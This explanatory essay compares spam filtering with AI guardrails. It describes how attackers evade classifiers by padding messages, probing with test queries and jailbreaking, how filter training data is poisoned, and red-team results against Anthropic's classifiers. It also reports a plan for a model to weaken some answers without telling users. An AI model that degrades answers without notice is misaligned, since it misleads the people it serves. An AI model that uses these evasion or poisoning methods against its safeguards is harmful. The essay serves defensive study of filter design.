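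When a filter is wrong, silent deletion does the most damage, because neither the sender nor the recipient knows there is anything to fix. Section 6.2 of *RFC 5321*, the internet's mail standard (Klensin, 2008), allows servers to drop mail silently but calls the practice dangerous, because people expect mail to be either delivered or returned, and misuse could undermine confidence in email as a whole. It reserves silent dropping for messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise unacceptable. Another section lets a server openly reject mail for any reason its operator likes, but warns that if too many operators used that right freely, people could no longer count on email reaching everyone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, has since approved an updated version.

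Telling the sender that a message was rejected is hard because spammers forge return addresses. If a server accepts a spam message and later sends a rejection notice, the notice may go to an innocent stranger. *RFC 5321, 5322* (Sherman, 2008) quotes a mail administrator who couldn't see how to follow advice to avoid discarding mail silently but also to send notices only where they would be useful. The usual solution is to refuse the message while the sending server is still connected, which leaves that server to inform its own user. An IETF document on mail-filtering scripts recommends this because it makes misdirected notices less likely.

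In a 2006 mailing-list thread called *Spam filtering bcps* (best current practices), network operators disagreed about whether to notify the sender when a filter blocked a message. One wrote that telling the sender is always a good idea because every spam filter has false positives. Another was content with silent deletion as long as fewer than one message in a million was an error, though this operator was also considering a quarantine. The false positive rate Google later gave for Gmail, 0.05%, is 500 times higher than that limit.

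When a spam filter flags a legitimate email, the person who needs to know is often the recipient. The service can put flagged messages in a junk folder, where the recipient can check them, without alerting a sender who may be an attacker. AI guardrails lack this advantage because a chatbot's user is both the person who needs an explanation and the suspected attacker, so the service can't explain a flag to honest users without also explaining it to dishonest ones.

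### How a milder action changes the threshold

Androutsopoulos and colleagues chose cost ratios that set the threshold at 0.999 for deleting a message but only 0.5 for marking it and leaving it in the inbox. A filter needs less evidence to take a milder action.

AI developers can also choose among several actions. They can refuse, give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details, or use a fallback, which hands the request to a weaker model. A milder action usually prevents less harm, however, so the calculation has to include the harm that remains. Take these invented costs:

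| Action | Cost if the request is harmless | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | $0 | $100,000 |
| Fall back to a weaker model | $1 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | $10 | $0 |

If the developer can only answer or refuse, it should refuse once the chance of harm, *P*, passes about 1 in 10,000. If it can also use a fallback, it should do so once *P* passes about 1 in 90,000, because the expected harm prevented, *P* × $90,000, then exceeds the expected cost to harmless users, (1 − *P*) × $1. It should refuse once *P* passes about 1 in 1,100, because the expected harm remaining under the fallback, *P* × $10,000, then exceeds the extra expected cost of refusing harmless users, (1 − *P*) × $9.

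The fallback therefore makes the filter act on evidence nine times weaker than before, but refuse only on evidence nine times stronger. Requests in between get a weaker answer, much as SpamBayes puts uncertain messages in an "unsure" folder. This helps users who would otherwise have been refused and hurts those who would otherwise have got a full answer.

The total cost falls, but the filter will probably interfere with more people, since many more harmless requests score above 1 in 90,000 than above 1 in 10,000. It is therefore important not to underestimate the cost of the milder action. If a fallback actually costs a harmless user $5, the lower threshold should be about 1 in 18,000, and a developer who assumed $1 would interfere with many people unnecessarily.

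A developer can also go beyond refusing a request and pause the whole chat, so that the user has to start again. This stops an attacker from rewording a request over and over in the same conversation. But an honest user loses everything they built up in the chat, so a pause needs stronger evidence than a refusal.

### Partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to either comply or refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. When asked for the electrical specifications of a circuit for igniting a firework compound, o3 answered one wording in full and refused another, although both asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications and said so, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered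 a template for the calculation without numbers.

OpenAI first trained the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and learns from the scores they receive. Each reply got a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was

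*r* = *h* × *s*.

A full answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A careful partial answer that scored 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Useful alternatives count as helpful even when the model doesn't do what the user asked.

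Multiplying the scores also means that a slightly less safe reply can score higher if it is more helpful. In the same example, a reply that scored 0.8 for both safety and helpfulness would get 0.64, more than the perfectly safe reply. OpenAI limits this effect by giving intermediate safety scores only to borderline, low-severity violations, but the approach is still less strict than a rule that forbids every violation.

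Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with AI models grading the replies. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The first comparison is better evidence about the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In that comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

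Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to another 2,000 prompts:

| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A miss usually helps an attacker less when the model gives a partial answer that says slightly too much than when it misjudges their intent and answers in full.

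The largest gain in helpfulness should be read more cautiously. In the matched pair, safe completions scored more than one point higher on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain could come from politer and more informative refusals, which may not be what the user needed.

The partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested never mentioned that anything was missing, a problem that GPT-5's firework reply does avoid. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, keeping the model's decision to refuse and changing only the wording, steering it towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

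### Falling back to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 passes many flagged requests to Claude Opus, a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company's apps do this automatically and notify the user. Developers using the model's programming interface get a refusal and a category of reason by default, and have to turn on the fallback themselves. A false positive can therefore give an app user a slightly worse answer, or break the product of a developer who hasn't turned on the fallback.

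Fable 5 also keeps Anthropic's older classifiers, which block harmful chemical and biological requests outright. The combination resembles the two thresholds above, with a mild action for a broad range of suspicious topics and a severe one for requests that look clearly dangerous.

Falling back to another model can lower performance much less than refusing. The system card reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computing tasks, and fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Mythos 5, the same model without these filters, scored 88%. If the attempts that fell back were typical in difficulty and had instead ended in refusals that scored zero, the score would have dropped by about 18 points, about five times the actual drop of 3.7.

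But Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5, and Fable 5 lost about 70% of that lead by falling back in a fifth of attempts. Some of this loss may be chance. The filters may also tend to trigger on the tasks where the stronger model helps most. If so, an average over all tasks understates how much the fallback hurts people who chose Fable 5 for those tasks.

Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended this choice, arguing that Anthropic wasn't going to release the model unfiltered, so the realistic alternative was getting Opus all the time rather than 5% of the time. That is a good reason to have released Fable 5 with such strict filters, but it doesn't help Anthropic decide how strict they should be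 now, because every harmless request that a better threshold would have let through is still a loss. thezvi also wanted the company to reduce the 5% to 1%, and then to 0.1%.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the system card said the company would limit the model's help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the systems used to train large models, without telling users. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of handing them over to Opus, but it would answer less well because the system would alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's activations or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the affected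 requests, about 0.03% of traffic, to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The plan drew furious criticism. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", Understanding AI reported. By June 11 Anthropic had backed down. It said in a statement that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

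Anthropic hid the limits because users who can see when a filter triggers can change their wording until it doesn't. A visible filter therefore has to block more than the requests it is meant to stop, which means more false positives. A hidden filter can be narrower because users don't know where its edges are. Anthropic said hiding the limits had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. thezvi accepted this reasoning and passed on jokes from users who said they were already choosing their words to avoid the filters.

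The objection is that a hidden limit also harms people whose requests it never affects. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the system deliberately weakened the reply. thezvi argued that if 0.03% of requests trigger the limit but people worry about it on 3%, the worry does more damage than a visible fallback on 0.3% would. At those rates, there are ten worried requests for every visible fallback, so the hidden limit is worse if each worry does more than a tenth of the harm of a fallback, even ignoring the harm to the requests it weakens. The 3% is a guess, but rerunning an experiment to check a suspicious answer could easily do a researcher more than a tenth of the harm of a fallback.

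Nathan Lambert made a related argument in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He thought Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even very sensitive ones, and asked why AI research couldn't have the same. He called a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notice to the user. He also suspected that the limits were there to protect Anthropic's lead, and secrecy made that suspicion harder to answer. After the reversal, he praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

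thezvi pointed out that every AI company's training weakens some answers in ways users can't see. That is true, and it makes the line between a hidden limit and an ordinary model hard to draw. But a general weakness affects everyone who asks the same thing, and outsiders can measure it. Fable 5's limits depended on a secret judgement about each request.

The mail standard's reasoning applies here too. Silent deletion also keeps information from attackers, but the standard reserves it for near-certain cases because it undermines everyone else's confidence in email. Fable 5's hidden limits were arguably worse than a deleted email, since a missing reply eventually makes people suspicious, while a weakened answer looks complete. The secrecy may not have lasted against its main targets either. According to thezvi, Anthropic was mostly concerned about foreign adversaries, and a well-funded laboratory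 could find where Fable 5's answers got worse by comparing them with those of other models. An academic with a small budget would find that much harder.

A notice doesn't have to reveal everything. Fable 5's programming interface now returns a broad reason for each flag, which is enough for an honest developer to switch models or appeal. An attacker still learns whether each attempt triggered the filter, but not which words triggered it, and the developer can limit the number of attempts per account.

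## Testing against people who adapt to the filter

People who want to get past a filter change what they send once they learn what it blocks. A miss rate measured on last month's spam, or on a fixed collection of old attacks, can therefore be far too low. In 2004 and 2005, spam researchers measured the size of this error by taking the spammer's role.

For *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu took a short advertisement that two filters caught easily and made 1,000 versions of it, each padded with 100 common English words. SpamBayes, the filter with the "unsure" folder, accepted 943 of them as good mail and was unsure about the other 57, because the innocent words outweighed the suspicious ones. After SpamBayes was trained on the original advertisement, it still accepted 735 versions.

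The other filter, CRM114, caught every version. The padding even raised its spam scores, perhaps because CRM114 recognised suspicious sequences of words. A disguise that beats one filter may fail against another. Wittel and Wu used only one advertisement, so their results are weak evidence of how often padding works in general.

A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, ran a much larger test. They trained two filters on about half a million Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. One was a naive Bayesian filter. The other, called a maximum entropy filter, sets the weights of all the words together, so it doesn't have to assume that words are independent evidence. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

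| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses good words from public texts | 112 words | 149 words |
| Sends a few thousand test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Sends 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the other filter. But it gave a few words very large weights, so a spammer who could find those words by testing needed only a handful of them to get past it. A developer who compares filters only on ordinary traffic could well choose the one that is easier to evade.

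The filters' vulnerability also depended on the threshold. Lowd and Meek had set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they blamed partly on inconsistent labels. When they tried 5%, the filters became more vulnerable. Raising a threshold spares legitimate mail, but it also leaves blocked spam closer to the threshold, so spammers need to disguise it less. A test on undisguised spam therefore underestimates how much more spam a filter will miss when it is set to produce fewer false positives.

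Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective as a defence. Under their strongest attack, the naive Bayesian filter blocked 87% less spam and the other filter blocked 99.9% less. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam had the same kind of padding, and gave those messages extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This defence works only if the provider retrains faster than spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped that this would be the case. Frequent retraining also gives spammers a reason to corrupt the training data.

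They considered making the filter's verdicts partly random, so that a spammer would learn less from test messages. But a spammer could send each test several times and average the results, and ordinary users would have to put up with the extra mistakes.

### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. Each mistake counts against the filter. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses one point for each word added to it. The spammer will therefore add at most about 20 words to get a message past the filter, and will leave the message unchanged if that isn't enough.

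They tried this on the linguistics mailing-list collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used, counting one false positive as equal to ten misses. An ordinary naive Bayesian filter missed 94 of the 481 spams. After the spammer adapted to the filter, it missed all 481.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for how spammers respond. For each message, it works out which spams a spammer would have turned into that message and adds up how common those spams are. It treats a message that only just looks innocent as suspicious, because a spammer trying to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message will pass. The new filter missed 93 spams, one fewer than the ordinary filter had missed before anyone tried to evade it.

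False positives also fell, from two to none. In the model, spammers always disguise a message when they can do so easily, so a slightly suspicious message with no sign of disguise is probably legitimate.

These results are a best case, because each player knew the other's costs and the filter could predict exactly how the spammer would disguise a message. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the filter's performance swung between two levels indefinitely. Once the filter stopped treating the words spammers added as signs of legitimate mail, spammers dropped them. The filter then began treating those words as signs of legitimate mail again, and spammers went back to using them.

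### How the best threshold moves

A smaller game with invented numbers shows how adaptation affects a threshold. Suppose a filter scores 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spams. Ninety of the spams score 10 and the other ten score 7. Among the legitimate messages, 20 score at least 3, two of those score at least 6, and none scores 9 or more. One false positive is as bad as ten misses. The spammer earns 3 for each spam that gets through. Padding a message lowers its score but makes the advertisement less persuasive, which costs the spammer 1 per point.

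| Block scores of at least | False positives | Misses before spammer adapts | Total cost before | Misses after spammer adapts | Total cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Before the spammer adapts, the best threshold is 9. But a spam that scores 10 can get under that threshold by losing two points, which costs the spammer less than the 3 the spam earns, so all the spam gets through. With a threshold of 6, the same spam would have to lose five points, which is not worth it to the spammer, so only the ten milder spams get through. Once the spammer adapts, the best threshold is therefore 6, even though it blocks two legitimate messages that a threshold of 9 would let through.

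Now suppose each delivered spam earns 10. Even the heaviest disguise costs only 8, so all 100 spams get through at every threshold. The total costs become 100, 120 and 300, and the best threshold is 9 again, because the stricter ones block legitimate mail without stopping any spam. Tightening a filter helps only against people who will give up when disguise becomes more expensive. An AI developer who wants to tighten a guardrail after an attack should therefore ask whether the attackers would give up or just work harder.

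Real spammers can't see their scores and have to find out what passes by trial and error. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proposed judging a filter by how many test messages, or queries, a spammer needs to do this. The spammer starts with the message that would sell best and looks for a version that passes with as few changes as possible. For filters that add up the weights of the words present, they proved that a spammer can always find a version with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries grows with the size of the vocabulary, but slowly enough for the attack to be practical.

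In their experiments, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the spammer tried. More than half the time, the disguise they found was within 17% of the smallest change that would have worked. They designed their method to be easy to analyse, so a real spammer could probably manage with fewer queries. However, in 16% to 28% of runs, the method couldn't start.

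Whether 9,000 queries is a lot depends on what the spammer stands to gain. In their other paper, Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. AI developers can make queries harder to send by closing accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

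Spammers can't afford to disguise their messages in ways that lose many sales. In 2008, researchers infiltrated part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in its messages to point to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site. In 26 days, almost 350 million messages produced about 10,500 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,730 in total, or roughly $8 per million messages. Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost almost $80 per million messages at the time, so the campaign probably made money only because the people behind it ran the network themselves.

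If better filters had stopped 95% of the messages that still reached people, revenue would have fallen to about 40 cents per million messages sent. A spammer who spent $1 per million on sending would have gone from a profit of $7 to a loss of 60 cents. Sending twenty times as much spam would have multiplied the loss by twenty.

The same 95% block rate gives much less protection against someone who needs only one dangerous answer from an AI system and can keep trying. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, one answer takes 20 attempts on average and eight answers take 160, which one person could make in a day or two. But the filter would block about 152 of those 160 attempts, and a developer who tracks activity by account should notice.

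Disguising a request to get past an AI filter can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. When they disguised the questions using two methods that had beaten an older filter, its score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%.

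Wrong answers do the most to hinder attackers who can't recognise them. Sharma and colleagues worry mainly about people without scientific training, who need reliable answers to many questions in a row. Suppose a project has eight steps and the model's chance of getting each one right equals its GPQA score. The chance of getting all eight right is about 9% without a disguise, 0.3% with the milder one and 0.01% with the more damaging one. An attacker whose disguise gets a reply may therefore not get a useful answer. This calculation exaggerates the protection, though, because an attacker can ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

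Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, had already shown that this loss varies widely. Because it is hard to check whether bomb instructions are correct, they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then tried eight jailbreaks on them. All eight got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

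More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when given as much time to reason as possible. With the jailbreak that worked best against Anthropic's classifiers, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%.

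If a model normally gets each step right 90% of the time, a loss of 7.7% lowers its chance of getting all eight steps right from 43% to 23%. That is a much weaker barrier than Opus 4's scores suggested. Zhu and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

There are some reasons to think that disguising requests will continue to reduce a model's performance on certain kinds of work. The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required reasoning than on those that mostly required recall. In an early test where Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task by itself, the average loss was 40%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks couldn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages include many disguises that would fail in practice. Zhu and colleagues tested only one company's models, and they used harmless questions on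 the assumption that harmful ones would give similar results.

### Paying people to attack the filter

AI developers test how well a filter works against people who adapt to it mostly by red-teaming, which means asking people to attack it. For the 3,000-hour test of Anthropic's early classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

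One tester seemed to have evaded the classifier, but it had flagged the reply and a bug released part of it anyway. Testing the classifier alone would not have found that bug, so red-teamers need to attack the complete service.

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four later systems, using eight questions. An AI grader checked each answer against a list of details drawn from an unprotected model's answers, and passed it if it scored at least half as well as that model's answers. An attack method that passed on six or more questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

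| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers found one vulnerability for every 53,000 queries to the first system and one for every 198,000 to the last, so the vulnerability rate fell by almost three-quarters. The number of queries per vulnerability is similar to the measure that Lowd and Meek had proposed for spam filters twenty years earlier.

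The counts are very small, though. If the final cascade had been as easy to beat as the first system, testers would have found no more than one vulnerability about 15% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the three newer systems, as a group, are better than the first. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, and a result that low would occur less than 5% of the time if they were no better. Even this assumes that queries are independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

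The conditions also changed between tests. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also shifted the rewards towards methods that worked on more questions. These changes probably made the testers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement. On the other hand, the systems protected different Claude models, some of which may have been better at refusing on their own.

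Queries are also an awkward measure of effort. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final cascade and averaged 114 queries an hour, far more than anyone could carefully write by hand. A tester who uses a program to send thousands of poor attempts lowers the vulnerability rate even though the filter is no better. Hours are imperfect too, because a beginner's hour counts as much as an expert's. Reporting both, along with how long each successful attack took, is more informative.

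Testers found one vulnerability in the final cascade, and the person who found it said it took 30 hours. Neither that method nor any other they tried got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. But a reward of $35,000 attracts only people willing to work for that much, and a government or a well-funded group could spend far more.

### Why robustness means little without the refusal rate

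Overblocking lowers the miss rate in a red-team exercise, as it does in any other test. For example, a filter that blocks every question about biology will miss very few harmful requests in an exercise about biological weapons.

Suppose 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones, all from people who have adapted to the filter. Filter A misses ten of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 5,000. Filter B misses only one but wrongly blocks 2%, or about 200,000. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks, A's errors are as bad as 105,000 wrongful blocks and B's are as bad as 210,000. B would be the better choice only if a miss were worse than about 21,700 wrongful blocks.

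Some published guard models resemble B. *TRACE* found that the ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 wrongly flagged safe text far more often than they missed unsafe text, whether they checked prompts, a model's reasoning or its final answers. Their low miss rates come partly from flagging so much.

The same problem affects the comparison of Anthropic's two cascades. The final one had a lower vulnerability rate than the first, but it also refused more production queries, so some of its extra robustness may come from being stricter. Cunningham and colleagues could have settled this by adjusting both systems to refuse the same share of the same traffic and then having testers attack them again, although that would have been expensive.

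A filter's robustness score can also include refusals that came from the model behind it. When Sharma and colleagues tested a later version of their classifiers on automated attacks, the protected system refused more than 95% of them, but the model alone had already refused 14%. In other tests, the model makes nearly all the refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, compared two guards on attacks that used images. The system with the first guard refused all 100 attacks, and 99 of those refusals came from the guard. The system with the second guard refused 91, but this guard could read only text and blocked nothing, so all 91 refusals came from the model.

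A developer who put the second guard in front of a more compliant model would have no protection against such attacks. The guard's false positive rate would also be misleading, because guards that blocked none of the harmful images didn't block any harmless ones either. Counting the guard's refusals separately from the model's takes no extra work, since a guard that blocks a request replaces the model's reply, so each refusal comes from only one of them.

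Testers can also inflate a guard's results by giving it information it wouldn't have in real use. When Zhang and colleagues let a guard see the plain version of a disguised request, its share of the refusals rose to 99%. A real attacker would send only the disguised version.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) offers a good model for reporting. It covers guardrails for AI systems that act in an environment, such as robots, and gives four rates for each one:

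- how often a harmful instruction gets past the guardrail;
- how often the harm then actually happens;
- how often the guardrail blocks a safe instruction;
- how often the system completes a safe task.

The second rate is usually lower than the first, because the system may fail at a harmful task just as it can fail at a useful one. For a chatbot, the equivalent check would be whether a jailbroken answer is correct and detailed enough to help anyone. The fourth rate includes harm to users that a count of blocked requests would miss, such as when the guardrail lets a task start but interrupts it halfway.

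The false positive rate can also rise after a red-team exercise, because developers usually retrain the filter on the attacks that worked, and it may learn to treat features that harmless requests share as signs of an attack. Spam filters run the same risk when spammers pad their messages with ordinary words. A retrained filter treats those words as weaker evidence that a message is legitimate, and people's real mail is full of them. Wittel and Wu wanted researchers to measure how many more false positives such retraining causes. An AI developer can do so by rerunning the over-refusal tests after every fix, with new harmless requests that resemble the attack the fix was meant to stop.

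## Protecting the filter's training data from poisoning

Retraining on recent attacks helps a filter keep up, but the filter then learns from text its attackers wrote. Attackers can exploit this by poisoning the filter, or corrupting its training data so that it makes errors later. Unlike evasion, which only disguises a message, poisoning changes the filter, so it can affect messages that other people send.

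A poisoner may want to get bad messages through, for example by training the filter to treat an advertisement's wording as harmless. They may instead want the filter to block so much good mail that people switch it off, which lets all the spam through. Or they may want it to block only certain messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

An attacker can make a filter block good mail even if every message is labeled correctly. As with padded spam, the recipient marks the attacker's message as spam, and the filter learns to treat the ordinary words in it as signs of spam.

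### The SpamBayes experiments

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that an attacker could make SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on everyone's mail, that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and that the filter always learned the attack emails as spam.

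In their dictionary attack, each email contains a huge list of ordinary words. SpamBayes scores words much as Graham's filter did. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain a word and *g* is the share of good messages that do, the score, leaving out an adjustment for rarely seen words, is

*s* / (*s* + *g*).

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spams and 5,000 good messages, and a colleague's surname appears in ten of the good messages and none of the spams. The surname has a score of 0, the lowest possible spam score. If the filter then learns from 100 attack emails that contain the surname, the share of spams containing it (*s*) rises to about 2% while the share of good messages containing it (*g*) stays at 0.2%, and its score jumps to 0.91. If the same emails also contained a common word that had appeared in 500 good messages and 50 spams, that word's score would rise only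 from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack does the most damage to names and technical terms, which are often the best evidence that a message is real.

Nelson and colleagues tested attack emails built from two word lists on a filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One list was an English dictionary with 98,568 entries. The other contained the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. With 101 attack emails, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the informal words that people use in email.

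The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A provider could easily notice this if it looked at message length.

The focused attack is harder to notice because it targets one email that the attacker expects the victim to receive, and the rest of the victim's mail could arrive as usual. A dishonest contractor, for example, could send spam that mentions rival companies, their products and their employees, so that the filter blocks the rivals' bids. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 real emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to 5,000 training messages. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified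 the target 32% of the time.

Nelson and colleagues also tested two defences. One, called "reject on negative impact", checks each new message before the filter learns from it, by training small filters with and without the message and comparing how well they classify other mail. Each small filter learned from 20 messages and classified 50 others, and the results were averaged over five trials. Adding a dictionary email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more good messages, out of about 25. None of 120 ordinary spams increased that count by more than 4.4. A cutoff between those two numbers caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam.

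This defence requires several rounds of training for every message, which would take a lot of compute for a guardrail built on a language model. It also depends on a single message having a visible effect, which is much less likely when the training set has millions of examples. It failed against the focused attack because that attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, so the test messages may show no damage.

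The other defence adjusts the thresholds. Poisoning raises the scores of both good mail and spam, so a higher threshold might still separate them. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the data and used the other half to find new thresholds. With these, the filter never classified good mail as spam, although it marked a moderate amount "unsure". It also marked almost all the spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data. Users would have had to sort the spam by hand, so the attack would still have largely achieved its aim.

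### The dispute over real-world poisoning

Before these experiments, people in the industry had argued for years about whether anyone could poison a Bayesian filter in practice. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions tended to match what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little or no effect. Graham, whose filter was also Bayesian, had argued that spammers couldn't guess which words were typical of each person's real mail.

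Some of the disagreement arose because many people used "poisoning" to mean padding spam with innocent words, which is evasion. There was also some evidence of real poisoning. In 2004, Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common words to the spam that a filter learned from. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

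Graham-Cumming tried to poison a filter in the other direction, so that it would let more spam through. He needed 341,700 extra junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams past the filter, compared with about seven before the attack. The extra messages also reduced false positives slightly, and deleting rare words from the filter's memory would have defeated the attack. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

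Mason was similarly unworried when the SpamBayes paper appeared. In a mailing-list message titled *interesting paper*, he pointed out that the dictionary attack was very similar to the one in his 2004 study, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since (Mason, 2008). He still thought it might be worth rejecting harmful training messages, and suggested limiting how many words a filter learns from each message.

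Spammers probably had little reason to poison one person's filter. Making it block good mail would earn them nothing unless that person turned the filter off, and they would have to repeat the attack for every recipient. The large webmail companies changed this when they pooled their users' reports, because a false report could then help deliver spam to millions of people.

In 2010, Microsoft sued an alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter. His associate had argued that the messages weren't spam because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. According to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010), the alleged spammer was believed to have created those users' accounts so that he could move the messages himself.

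In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using hacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages, which let them keep sending from the same addresses for longer. By looking for groups of accounts that behaved alike, the researchers found 1.1 million that spammers may have controlled, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. A false positive does little harm if the provider only ignores the account's votes.

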